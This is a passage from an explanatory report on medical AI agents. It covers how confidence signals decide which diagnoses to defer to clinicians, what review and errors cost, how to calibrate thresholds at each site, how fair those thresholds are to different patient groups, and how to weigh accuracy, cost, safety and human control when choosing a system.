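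- **Hedging.** A program counts words such as "may", "suggest" and "possible" from a list of 35. A text with fewer of them gets a higher score.
- **Agreement across runs.** The agent works up the same patient five times. Another program turns each diagnosis into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists, and averages the similarity over all ten pairs.

A fourth option is to ask the model how confident it is, which takes little computation but is unreliable. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits in which models stated an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 on answers that were wrong. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model's mean confidence was about 74 when its predictions were right and 73 when they were wrong. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

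### What agreement across five runs achieved

Zhang and colleagues adapted MIRA, the simulated-hospital agent, to run on a hospital's own machines. They tested it on 551 of MIRA's 574 cases, leaving out pancreatic cancer because its diagnosis depends heavily on images. The confidence experiments used the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, which averaged 88.4% accuracy in single runs. With its five runs combined, it diagnosed 499 of the 551 patients correctly and 52 wrongly.

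The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well each signal separates correct diagnoses from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked correct diagnosis has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Agreement between the five diagnoses reached 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability. Hedging worked best in the written reasoning, where it reached 0.792. The density of medical terms in the reasoning scored 0.426, slightly worse than chance, so heavy use of medical terms is no reason to trust a diagnosis.

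In a stress test, the researchers withheld the history from the simulated patient, which then made up its answers. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, and its AUC was 0.875. Token probability fell much less, and for pneumonia it rose even as accuracy declined. A hospital that relied on token probability could therefore miss cases where the agent had received poor information.

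With an agreement threshold of 0.90, the cases split as follows:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the case | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Clinician gets the case | 230 | 49 | 279 |

The agent kept 49.4% of cases, and 98.9% of its diagnoses in those cases were correct. About one in six deferred diagnoses was wrong, compared with one in 91 of those it kept, so reviewers would see the cases where errors are common. They would also receive 230 correct diagnoses, which they could change to wrong ones. Token probability was a worse filter. At a threshold of 0.98, it kept only 22.5% of cases, with 97.6% accuracy. Each filter let through about three errors, but token probability kept only 124 cases instead of 272.

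Three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the error rate among the kept cases runs from 0.4% to 3.2%. A language model marked the diagnoses, and its marks differed from those of a panel of physicians on 14 of 181. Those differences probably involve ambiguous cases, which the agent would tend to defer, but a few marking mistakes among the kept cases could still double the error count or reduce it to zero.

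Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with fewer and more runs at the same threshold.

| Runs per case | Retained accuracy | Coverage | Errors among kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.5% | 51.7% | 7 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 49.4% | 3 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 46.3% | 1 |

With ten runs instead of three, the agent sent about 30 more patients to clinicians and made six fewer errors on the cases it kept. Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one, and ten would presumably use about ten times as many. The runs can be done in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce computation.

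The agent could consult a second model, the medically trained MedGemma, which looked for weaknesses and dangerous alternatives in the agent's list of possible diagnoses. This critic used extra computation but did not improve accuracy, which was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it. Pneumonia was a partial exception.

### Getting a signal from a single run

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that five runs may not be necessary. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a single desktop machine. After the agent finishes its workup, the same model receives the findings, but not the agent's diagnosis or reasoning. It rates on a five-level scale whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, and the software converts the model's probabilities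 for the five levels into a score.

On the same 551 cases, retained accuracy was 98.91% both for the half with the highest scores and for the half with the best agreement across five runs. The scores came from a single run, which needed about 80% less computation. When the team instead asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 1, it gave more than 60% of cases either 1.0 or 0.95, and because of these ties no threshold could select the most confident half.

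In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built Decision2Care, an agent that chooses each test and diagnosis from a list instead of writing text, and records a probability for every option. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' agent, running on three newer or larger models, on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases.

| | Decision2Care, one run | Zhang and colleagues' agent, five runs |
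|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single run | 86.5% | 86.1% to 91.7% |
| AUC of the confidence signal | 0.831 | 0.827 to 0.870 |
| Errors among the 269 most confident cases | 4 | 3 to 9 |
| Computation per case | $0.0024 | $0.19 to $0.73 |

Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest comparison model, was more accurate than Decision2Care overall but made only one fewer error among its 269 most confident cases. Much of its advantage was therefore in cases that a clinician would see anyway. A Decision2Care workup took 2.2 seconds, compared with more than 90 seconds for one run of the other agent. The shorter run time matters most to a hospital with limited computing capacity or patients who cannot wait.

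All these results come from records of the same Boston hospital, so they confirm one another less than results from three separate hospitals would. Self-checking also doesn't help every model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested it on general rather than medical questions. Having Qwen-7B verify its own answers cut its error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on one test, but the same procedure made two other models worse on another test.

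### Answers that are stable and wrong

Agreement across runs measures how consistently the agent gives the same answer. All five runs use the same model, instructions and record, so a mistake caused by any of these can appear in every run.

The problem was larger on VivaBench, a set of 990 published case reports from ten specialties. Zhang and colleagues ran it with Qwen-3.5, which diagnosed 72.2% of the cases correctly. The AUC for agreement was 0.719. Accuracy on the kept cases peaked at 89.9%, when 32.0% of cases were kept, which means about 32 errors among 317 cases.

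Physicians examined ten of these confident errors. In one, the agent diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Others were arguably not errors, because the reference diagnosis depended on later investigations. The Boston cases had similar problems. The agent repeatedly diagnosed one patient with an inflamed tag of fat on the bowel, as the radiologist had, but the hospital had no code for this, so it recorded diverticulitis instead.

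When information is missing, an agent can also give the same wrong answer on every run. Qiu and colleagues had their model identify the type of cancer from the written records of 181 patients with liver cancer. In the half of cases it scored as most certain, the model was right 98.9% of the time with complete records, 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions, and 84.6% without any imaging reports. Repeating the runs didn't solve the problem, because several patients received the same wrong diagnosis each time. Missing information did make the answers vary in Zhang and colleagues' stress test, but the two results together mean a hospital can't assume that an agent's answers will vary whenever a record is incomplete.

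A single-run score can also be high when the answer is wrong. One patient in Qiu and colleagues' study had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, but the ultrasound was ambiguous. The agent diagnosed only gallstone pain on its first run and the inflammation on the other four. The evidence score was high because the tests were complete, so the agent would have kept its wrong first answer, which agreement across runs would have corrected.

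Bao and colleagues traced each of Decision2Care's four confident errors to one imaging report. In one case, the patient had pancreatitis, but the report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering the enzyme test for pancreatitis. Repeating the diagnosis without the report corrected three of the four errors. This suggests it is more useful to remove the most influential result and see whether the diagnosis changes than to run the agent more times. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets the system ask for missing information, which is sometimes better than keeping the case or deferring it.

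### Running the agent locally or in the cloud

A hospital that runs an agent on its own machines keeps its records on site and decides when the model changes. Control over updates matters for deferral because a vendor's update could alter the confidence scores and make an existing threshold unsafe. Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent with five models on the same 551 cases to measure how much accuracy a hospital loses by hosting the model itself.

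| Model | Where it ran | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cloud | 90.7% |
| Qwen-3.5 | Local | 90.0% |
| GLM-5 | Local | 89.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Local | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS | Local | 85.3% |

The gap between the best local model and the cloud model is 0.7 points, or about four patients. The 98.9% retained accuracy is for GLM-4.5-Air, not the more accurate Qwen-3.5. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.2, but the gap was still small in Bao and colleagues' later comparison, where Claude Sonnet 5 reached 91.7% and GLM-5, which a hospital can host itself, reached 89.9%.

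The size of the local model matters more. Qwen-3.5 has 397 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware. Qiu and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model still diagnosed 84.0% of the 551 emergency cases correctly, but only 48.2% of 274 VivaBench cases. On the same VivaBench cases, a local model with 27 billion parameters scored 66.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the cloud, scored 73.4%. A small local model may be adequate for common emergencies but unsuitable for other hospital cases.

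### When it is cheaper to let the agent act alone

A retained accuracy of 98.9% sounds safe, but whether it justifies leaving a case to the agent depends on what an error costs and what review would achieve. Suppose that the agent's answer has a probability *p* of being wrong and that an uncorrected error causes harm worth *H*. Review costs *r* per case and catches a share *q* of errors. The expected costs are:

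acting alone: *pH*

review: *r* + (1 − *q*)*pH*

Acting alone is cheaper when *pH* < *r* + (1 − *q*)*pH*. Subtracting (1 − *q*)*pH* from both sides leaves *qpH* < *r*, so the condition is

*p* < *r* ÷ (*qH*)

If a review takes ten minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour, it costs $20. If it catches 50% of errors and the average error causes $10,000 of harm, the error rate limit for acting without review is $20 ÷ (0.5 × $10,000), or 0.4%. The 272 kept cases had an error rate of 1.1%, so under these assumptions a clinician should review them too. The expected cost per case would be about $110 without review and about $75 with it ($20 for the doctor's time and $55 for missed errors). The agent should keep these cases only if the average error causes less than about $3,600 of harm.

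Under this rule, a lower catch rate raises the limit, because review that misses most errors has little benefit. At the 34% catch rate of the dermatology physicians who used CORA, the limit would be 0.59%. The rule only compares letting the agent act alone with the hospital's current review, so a high limit may be a reason to improve the review instead of giving the agent more authority.

Reviewers also change correct answers. If they do so in a share *w* of the correct cases, and each such change causes harm worth *K*, review costs an additional *w*(1 − *p*)*K*. The limit becomes

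*p* < (*r* + *wK*) ÷ (*qH* + *wK*)

The table keeps the other values the same.

| Wrongful override rate | Limit if a wrongful override costs $10,000 | Limit if it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 0.5% | 1.39% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 2.35% | 0.60% |
| 5% | 9.45% | 1.39% |

If wrongly overriding a correct diagnosis does as much harm as one of the agent's own errors, one such override in about 280 correct cases is enough to reverse the decision for the 272 kept cases. Much higher rates are plausible. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of image-reading AI, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. But many overrides replace a good plan with a slightly worse one, so the right-hand column may often be more realistic. A hospital therefore has to measure how much harm overrides do as well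 as how often they happen.

The rule applies to each individual case, while 1.1% is an average over all kept cases. If all three errors were among the 72 kept cases closest to the threshold, those cases would have an error rate of 4.2% and the other 200 would have no errors. The threshold should therefore be the score at which a case's chance of error reaches the limit, even if the average for all kept cases is lower. Finding it requires converting agreement scores into error rates, because a score of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

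The harm from an error also depends on the action. With the same review cost and catch rate, the limit is 8% for an error that costs $500 to put right and 0.04% for one that costs $100,000. An agent might therefore renew a skin cream on its own but refer a blood thinner to a clinician at the same confidence score. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) calls for limits that are tied to the action and checked against actual error rates. The clinicians surveyed rejected autonomous prescribing without such checks.

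### Setting the threshold again at each site

A threshold that works in one system may fail in another that looks almost identical. Zhang and colleagues replaced only the program that compares the wording of the diagnoses. At a threshold of 0.85, coverage rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, but retained accuracy did not improve. Bao and colleagues applied the published threshold of 0.90 to the same agent with three other models and a wider range of diseases. The agent kept 54.9% to 62.8% of the cases, and 1.6% to 4.0% of the kept diagnoses were wrong, compared with 1.1% in the original study.

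Qiu and colleagues propose that each hospital set its own threshold. The hospital collects 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses, decides in advance to keep the top half, and notes the score that separates the halves. It then calculates a lower confidence bound for the accuracy of the kept cases. If the bound reaches 95%, the agent can use the single-run score. If not, the hospital tests agreement across five runs, and if that also fails, every case goes to a clinician. Choosing the threshold with the highest coverage on these cases is unsafe, because the choice partly reflects chance and often fails on new patients.

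The team simulated this procedure 200 times on each of several sets of cases. The single-run score passed in 98% of simulations on the 551 emergency cases, but in only 17.5% on 599 patients with one of four abdominal conditions, even though both sets came from the same hospital. The abdominal conditions resemble one another more closely, so most simulations on that set needed five runs. On VivaBench no score passed, even with the target lowered to 90%, and the procedure correctly deferred every case.

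The target of 95% is lenient. If a review costs $20 and catches half of errors, a 5% error rate is acceptable only if the average error costs less than $800. Stricter targets need many more cases. When the researchers raised the target to 98%, every case went to a clinician in more than 85% of the simulations on both sets of Boston patients. If half of 300 calibration cases are kept, one error among those 150 is enough to miss that target. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 0.4% takes 750 kept cases without an error, or about 1,500 cases in total at 50% coverage. Few hospitals will have that many recent cases with carefully checked diagnoses for one narrow task.

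### Who benefits from a single threshold

An average over all kept cases can hide large differences between patients. Decision2Care kept 130 of its 148 appendicitis patients and diagnosed all of them correctly. For the other 11 diseases together, it kept 139 of 398 patients and got four wrong, an error rate of 2.9%. A hospital with fewer appendicitis patients would see lower coverage and lower accuracy on the cases the agent kept. In Qiu and colleagues' complete liver records, every patient the agent kept had the more common cancer, so all patients with the rarer one went to a clinician.

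Age raises a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in older patients than in younger adults on both sets of Boston records, while differences between the sexes were smaller. If agreement falls along with accuracy, the agent will defer older patients more often, giving them more attention from doctors but possibly a longer wait. If agreement does not fall enough, the agent will keep more wrong diagnoses for older patients instead of deferring to a doctor. An exploratory analysis suggested that a fixed threshold gives unequal results across age groups, but it can't show whether the cause is the model, the records or harder cases.

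Suppose an agent handles 200 younger patients and 100 older patients without deferring them to a clinician, and makes one error in the younger group and three in the older one. Its overall accuracy on these cases is 98.7%, but its error rate is 0.5% for younger patients and 3% for older ones. A single score threshold therefore exposes the two groups to different risks. If the deferral rule sets the same maximum error rate for everyone, older patients need a higher threshold. Frail older patients may need an even higher one, because the same mistake would do them more harm. A hospital should report coverage, errors and the waiting time for deferred patients in each group. Zhang and colleagues' three errors are too few for this, so the hospital will need many more cases.

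### What happens after a case is deferred

Deferral can change how a clinician treats the case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and an AI that predicted pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Withholding potentially harmful predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, reports that clinicians who were told the model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. Perhaps they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which is impossible in live care, so a real deferral system could do worse.

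Showing reviewers the agent's diagnosis is also risky, because diagnoses in deferred cases are often wrong and a busy reviewer may accept them. Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the agent's diagnosis and reasoning by default and showing the findings with a low-reliability warning, but they did not test this with clinicians. The design would probably reduce automation bias, but reviewers would have to do more of the work themselves, so each review would take longer.

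The teams led by Zhang, Qiu and Bao all tested agent deferral on past records, so no clinician received a deferred case and no patient had to wait for a clinician. All three teams call for prospective studies. Utah's prescription pilot comes closer to a live test because its requests came from real patients. But a physician saw every request in the published results, so the results don't show what would happen to patients if the agent failed to defer a case it should have.

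## Weighing the four criteria when they conflict

A hospital that measures accuracy, computational cost, safety and human control will often find that a different system does best on each. The criteria can also conflict within one system. Running every workup five times helps the software pick out doubtful cases, but it uses five times the computation and still sends half the patients to a doctor. The hospital has to decide how much of one criterion it will give up for another, and which criteria it won't compromise on, because more measurement can't settle those choices.

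### What the published frameworks leave open

*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) maps 557 studies and proposes six dimensions for evaluating medical agents. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey centred on imaging agents, proposes five. The table shows where the four criteria fall in each list.

| Criterion | Fan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
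|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Task performance | Reasoning quality, which covers the steps as well as the answer |
| Computational cost | Part of process reliability | Efficiency |
| Clinical safety | Safety | Safety |
| Human control | Parts of safety and of clinical utility | Part of user experience |
| Remaining dimensions | Evidence traceability, external validation | Robustness |

Human control is not a separate dimension in either list. One list puts appropriate escalation under safety and clinicians' override rates under clinical utility. The other puts deferral under user experience, alongside asking clarifying questions. An agent could therefore score well on every dimension even if nobody had assessed what it may do without being asked. Xu and colleagues make governance more visible by including it in one of their three layers of evaluation.

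The lists also give little guidance for cases where dimensions conflict. Fan and colleagues state that strength on one dimension does not compensate for weakness on another. Taken literally, that rules out averaging the six dimensions into one score, but it sets no minimum for any of them, so a hospital still doesn't know when a weakness should rule a system out. Zhu and colleagues come closer to a rule for weighing accuracy against computational cost. They want evaluators to report accuracy at a fixed budget, along with the accuracy gained from each additional tool call. A fixed budget lets a hospital compare accuracy without deciding how to weigh it against token use, but it doesn't help when the more accurate system is also more dangerous. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, who use three dimensions, call for stricter evaluation of more autonomous systems but don't specify how much stricter.

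One formula in the review by Fan and colleagues does trade one outcome against another. Net benefit compares the patients whom a test rightly flags with those it wrongly flags:

net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor whose threshold for ordering a scan is a 10% risk of appendicitis considers finding one case worth nine needless scans. In the earlier invented example, an agent detected 95 of 100 cases of appendicitis among 1,000 patients and wrongly suspected it in 180 others. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.095 − 0.180 ÷ 9, or 0.075, while scanning everybody has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 50%, the same agent's net benefit is −0.085, which is worse than scanning nobody, so whether it is worth using depends on the threshold.

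Net benefit works only for a yes-or-no outcome tied to a defined action. Fan and colleagues warn against applying it to open-ended work with many steps, which includes much of what an agent does.

### Four ways to choose

| Method | Rule | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove dominated systems | Drop a system if another matches or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one | Results for all systems on the same cases | Several systems usually remain |
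| Set floors | Keep a system only if it meets every minimum, then compare the rest | A minimum for each protected criterion and enough cases to test it | Small differences near a floor decide everything |
| Add weighted scores | Score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where *w* is a weight and *x* a result on a common scale | Weights and a scale for each criterion | A strong result can hide a dangerous one, and the scale can change the ranking |
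| Estimate expected loss | Loss = sum of (expected number of each event × cost of that event) | Event rates and a value for each kind of harm | Guesses about harm can determine the answer |

Removing dominated systems is the least controversial of these, because it requires no weights. Whatever its priorities, a hospital has no reason to pick a system that another one matches or beats on every criterion. On the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, for example, Microsoft's MAI-DxO with a budget was slightly more accurate than plain o3 at less than a third of the cost of care. Plain o3 and GPT-4o are both dominated on those two criteria. The three MAI-DxO settings remain, and the rule can't rank them because each increase in accuracy also costs more. *Adaptive data-driven selection of sequences of biological and cognitive markers*, a 2023 study of dementia diagnosis, similarly reports that some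 procedures are worse on every count but that no simple measure ranks the others.

Adding a criterion can also return a dominated system to the Pareto frontier. Plain o3 presumably needs less computation than a panel of five simulated doctors, so making token count a separate criterion would put plain o3 back on the frontier, even though it saves at most about 15 cents a case. A hospital can prevent this by deciding beforehand which differences are too small to matter.

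A safety floor prevents better scores on other criteria from making up for unacceptable safety. The floor has to apply to the upper confidence limit of the error rate instead of the observed rate, because otherwise smaller tests would be easier to pass. If the floor is a severe-error rate of at most 1%, the rule of three requires 300 cases without a severe error. An agent tested on only 200 cases hasn't yet met the floor, even if it made no severe errors.

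A safety floor can separate agents that barely differ. If two agents have upper limits of 0.9% and 1.1%, a 1% floor keeps the first and excludes the second, even if the second is far more accurate. A floor also doesn't distinguish between agents that pass it, so a hospital should still compare those agents on safety along with the other criteria. If no agent passes, the hospital can lower the autonomy level and test against a floor suited to that level. The floor can reasonably be looser for an agent that only drafts orders than for one that sends them.

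### How a poor system can change a weighted ranking

A weighted score is appealing largely because it always produces a winner. But it lets an agent that misses more ectopic pregnancies make up the lost points by answering faster, and including a system that nobody would buy can change how the other agents rank.

*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a medical example of such a score. Its system answers easy exam questions with one model and brings in more for hard ones. The main model gives each answer option a probability. A statistical method called conformal prediction then keeps every option above a cut-off, which is calibrated on similar questions so that the right option should be kept about 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the system gives that answer, but if several remain, it recruits specialist agents that search a medical manual. With the older DeepSeek-V3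 model, ConfAgents scored 75.7% on MedQA exam questions and took 66 seconds per question. Using the full team on every question scored 76.5% but took 193 seconds per question.

To combine accuracy and speed, Zhao and colleagues define a Balanced Efficiency Score:

score = normalised accuracy − normalised time

Normalising puts each result on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual method subtracts the lowest result from each one and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest, so the scale depends on which systems are compared.

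Suppose system A is 80% accurate and takes 30 seconds, while system B is 70% accurate and takes 10 seconds. If only these two are compared, A scores 1 − 1 and B scores 0 − 0, so they tie. Any two systems will tie if one is more accurate and the other is faster. A third system breaks the tie. A is both more accurate and faster than system C, which is 75% accurate and takes 50 seconds, and B has the same advantage over system D, which is 30% accurate and takes 20 seconds.

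| Systems compared | Score of A | Score of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.00 | 0.00 | Tie |
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.00 | A |
| A, B and D | 0.00 | 0.80 | B |
| A, B, C and D | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |

The order of A and B reverses when D replaces C as the third system, or when D is added alongside C, even though neither A nor B has changed. D changes the implicit exchange rate between accuracy and time. With A, B and C, accuracy spans 10 points and time spans 40 seconds, so one point is worth four seconds. D stretches the accuracy range to 50 points, so a point is worth only 0.8 seconds. A takes two more seconds for each point by which it beats B, so it ranks above B at the first rate and below B at the second. A vendor could exploit this by adding a poor product of its own to the comparison.

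A fixed exchange rate removes the problem. If a hospital decides before the test that one accuracy point is worth four seconds, A stays ahead of B whichever other systems are tested. Removing dominated systems before scoring also helps, although adding another undominated system could still change the scale.

Zhao and colleagues label the published scores for ConfAgents as GPT-4o results, but the scores don't follow from the GPT-4o accuracies and times in the same paper. The formula gives GPT-4o with two worked examples in its prompt a score of 0.74 on MedQA, while the paper reports 0.00. The published scores are closer to what the DeepSeek-V3 results would give, so the table may be mislabelled. Recalculating from the GPT-4o results leaves ConfAgents first on MedQA, but on another exam set, MedBullets, it scores 0.56 against 0.89 for the simple prompt. Readers could not have noticed this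 from the combined scores alone, which is a good reason to publish the accuracy and time behind them.

### Paying for one more correct diagnosis

Incremental cost-effectiveness keeps cost and benefit apart and asks what each step up in price buys:

ratio = additional cost ÷ additional benefit

The table applies this to the three MAI-DxO settings, comparing each with the one above it.

| Setting | Correct diagnoses | Cost of care per case | Cost per additional correct diagnosis |
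|---|---|---|---|
| With a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | Starting point |
| No budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $117,000 |
| Several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 | $68,000 |

The middle setting is never the best choice, whatever a correct diagnosis is worth, because the second step costs less per additional correct diagnosis than the first. Economists call this extended dominance. A health system willing to pay $117,000 for an additional correct diagnosis should also pay $68,000 for the next one, so it would go on to several panels. A system unwilling to pay $117,000 has no reason to move from the budgeted setting to the middle one.

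With the middle setting ruled out, the remaining choice is between the budget setting and several panels. Using several panels costs $4,788 more per case and is 5.6 percentage points more accurate, which works out to about $85,500 per additional correct diagnosis. The budget setting is best unless an additional correct diagnosis is worth more than that. Combining the two is also better than using the middle setting. If a random 36% of patients got several panels and the rest got the budget setting, average accuracy would match the middle setting's 81.9%, but at about $4,100 per case instead of $4,735. In practice, a hospital would want to choose the 36% by the difficulty of their cases.

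This conclusion rests on very few patients. The three settings solved about 243, 249 and 260 of the 304 cases. Had the middle one solved 252, its ratio would have been about $79,000, the next step would have cost about $93,000, and the middle setting would have stayed in. Chance could easily produce a difference of three cases. Nori and colleagues did find a statistically significant gain over plain o3 for several panels but not for the middle setting, which gives the ordering some support. Rather than discard the middle setting on the averages alone, a hospital should resample the 304 cases many times, recalculate the ratios each time, and report how often that setting drops out.

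The ratio also treats every correct diagnosis as equally valuable, so finding a treatable infection counts the same as identifying an untreatable disease. For this reason, health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, but these can't be calculated from the benchmark because it covers only diagnosis.

### Three review policies for the same 551 patients

A hospital can use expected loss to compare different agents or different ways of using the same agent. Zhang and colleagues studied 551 patients. The agent kept 272 cases, with three wrong diagnoses, and deferred 279, with 49 wrong diagnoses. A hospital could use this agent without review, have doctors review every case, or have them review only the deferred cases.

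Suppose that reviewers catch half the errors they see. Without review, all 52 errors remain. Reviewing every case leaves 26. Deferral leaves 27.5, which is the three errors that no doctor sees plus half of the other 49. The last column repeats the calculation with a catch rate of 90%.

| Policy | Agent runs | Reviews | Errors left, 50% catch rate | Errors left, 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
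| No review | 551 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| Review of every case | 551 | 551 | 26 | 5.2 |
| Deferral after five runs | 2,755 | 279 | 27.5 | 7.9 |

At equal catch rates, deferral is slightly less safe than full review. It halves the reviewing, however, and doctors with fewer cases may catch more. If *q* is the catch rate under full review and *d* the rate under deferral, deferral leaves fewer errors when

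3 + 49(1 − *d*) < 52(1 − *q*), or *d* > 52*q* ÷ 49

The better a hospital's reviewers are, the less it should expect deferral to improve safety. When full review catches 50% of errors, deferral has to catch more than about 53% of the errors in the cases doctors see. That looks attainable, because if a review normally takes ten minutes, spending the same total time on 279 cases would allow almost 20 minutes each. When full review catches 90%, deferral has to catch more than 95.5%, so doctors would have to cut the errors they miss by more than half. When full review catches more than about 94%, deferral can't catch more errors than full review, because doctors never see three of them.

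The total loss includes the cost of reviews and agent runs as well as errors. The next table is based on an assumed cost of $20 per review and $0.15 per agent run, which is roughly the upper end of what Bao and colleagues reported for this type of agent. Each remaining error counts as a loss of either $1,000 or $10,000.

| Policy | 50% catch rate, $1,000 per error | 50% catch rate, $10,000 per error | 90% catch rate, $1,000 per error | 90% catch rate, $10,000 per error |
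|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $52,000 | $520,000 | $52,000 | $520,000 |
| Review of every case | $37,000 | $271,000 | $16,000 | $63,000 |
| Deferral after five runs | $33,000 | $281,000 | $14,000 | $85,000 |

Deferral has the lowest loss until the cost per error reaches about $3,400 if reviewers catch 50% of errors, or about $1,900 if they catch 90%. Above that threshold, full review has the lowest loss. Computation hardly affects the choice here, because the 2,204 additional runs cost about $330, while the 272 avoided reviews save $5,440.

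The other assumptions affect it more.

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| One run makes the same 52 errors as five runs combined | Single runs averaged 88.4% accuracy, or about 64 errors | No review would leave 64 errors. Full review would leave 32 at a 50% catch rate, more than deferral, but 6.4 at 90%, still fewer |
| Reviewers never spoil a correct diagnosis | They did so in several studies | At a 2% wrongful override rate and a 50% catch rate, full review ends with 36 wrong diagnoses and deferral with 32 |
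| Reviewers catch the same share of errors in kept and deferred cases | An answer that all five runs agree on may be more convincing | If reviewers caught none of the three errors in kept cases, full review would also leave 27.5 |
| The agent keeps three of the 52 errors | The 95% interval runs from about one to nine | If it kept nine, deferral would leave 30.5 at a 50% catch rate |
| All errors do equal harm | NOHARM, for example, weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one | One fatal error among the three could outweigh all the saved reviews |
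| Deferred patients can wait safely | Nobody has tested this with live patients | Delay would add a loss to both policies that use review |
| The threshold and the reference diagnoses are right for the hospital's own patients | Error rates among kept cases rose when Bao and colleagues used other models and more diseases | The whole calculation would need new counts |

The assumption about single runs is enough by itself to reverse the result at a 50% catch rate. A hospital could avoid this assumption by using five runs under all three policies, at little additional computational cost. The comparison would then measure only the effect of review.

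None of the three policies dominates another, because the policy with the fewest errors needs the most reviews. A floor that allowed at most 1% of patients to leave with a wrong diagnosis would exclude all three at a 50% catch rate. At a 90% catch rate, full review would just meet the floor, with 5.2 errors in 551 patients, but the upper confidence limit on its error rate would exceed 1%.

### Whether human control can be traded

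These calculations measure the value of a doctor's review by the errors it prevents. People who see human control as a means of catching errors accept that a hospital should pay for review only while it prevents more harm than it causes. In the earlier example, the tired reviewer reduced the number of correct diagnoses from 90 to 88 per hundred patients. Anyone who defends keeping that reviewer unchanged has to justify the two additional wrong diagnoses to the patients who receive them.

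There are two reasons for the opposing view. First, somebody has to answer for a treatment decision by explaining it, admitting a mistake and putting it right, and software can't do this. Second, a patient who agreed to treatment by a doctor hasn't necessarily agreed to treatment by an agent. Neither reason weakens as the agent's error rate falls. Fan and colleagues point in this direction when they call for governance that settles which actions require approval and who is accountable for harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise requires companies to make high-risk systems open to human oversight, regardless of accuracy.

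Neither reason justifies requiring human approval of every action, though. Accountability requires a person with the power to change what happens, and a doctor who signs 50 renewals without reading them doesn't really use that power. A clinician who sets the agent's limits, studies its errors and can switch it off may be more answerable for its work. Consent requires patients to know about the agent and have a real alternative. In Utah's first pilot, patients can ask for a physician at any time. A patient could agree to let an agent act alone if refusing doesn't mean waiting for months.

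Treating control only as a means of reducing expected loss also tends to undervalue it, because evaluators calculate catch rates from errors in old cases or errors they thought to plant. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent misread every potassium result. A doctor's ability to notice the problem and stop the agent would be extremely valuable, but the benefit would not show up in a test without such an update.

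A hospital can sensibly treat a named responsible clinician, informed agreement and a working means of stopping the agent as floors, and let the number of individual reviews vary with the evidence. This won't satisfy someone who believes that patients have a right to a human decision about, say, ending treatment, even if the human decides worse. A hospital that accepts such a right should list the decisions the right covers and keep the agent at A2 or below for them, so that a person approves each one.

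### Who should set the weights

The value of preventing an error or saving a minute depends on who is assessing it. Levin (2026) modelled the financial value of AI that speeds up triage in emergency departments and found that traditional policy-level methods put it far below its value to hospital management. The lead authors work for a company, Danaher, so the larger figure deserves some caution. The difference is not surprising, though, because a hospital gains from a faster department, while an insurer may not save any money.

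The $3,400 switching point creates the same difficulty, because whoever assigns a dollar value to a wrong diagnosis largely chooses the policy. A finance department might count only the readmission and possible legal claims, while the patient would also count pain, lost wages and the risk of death.

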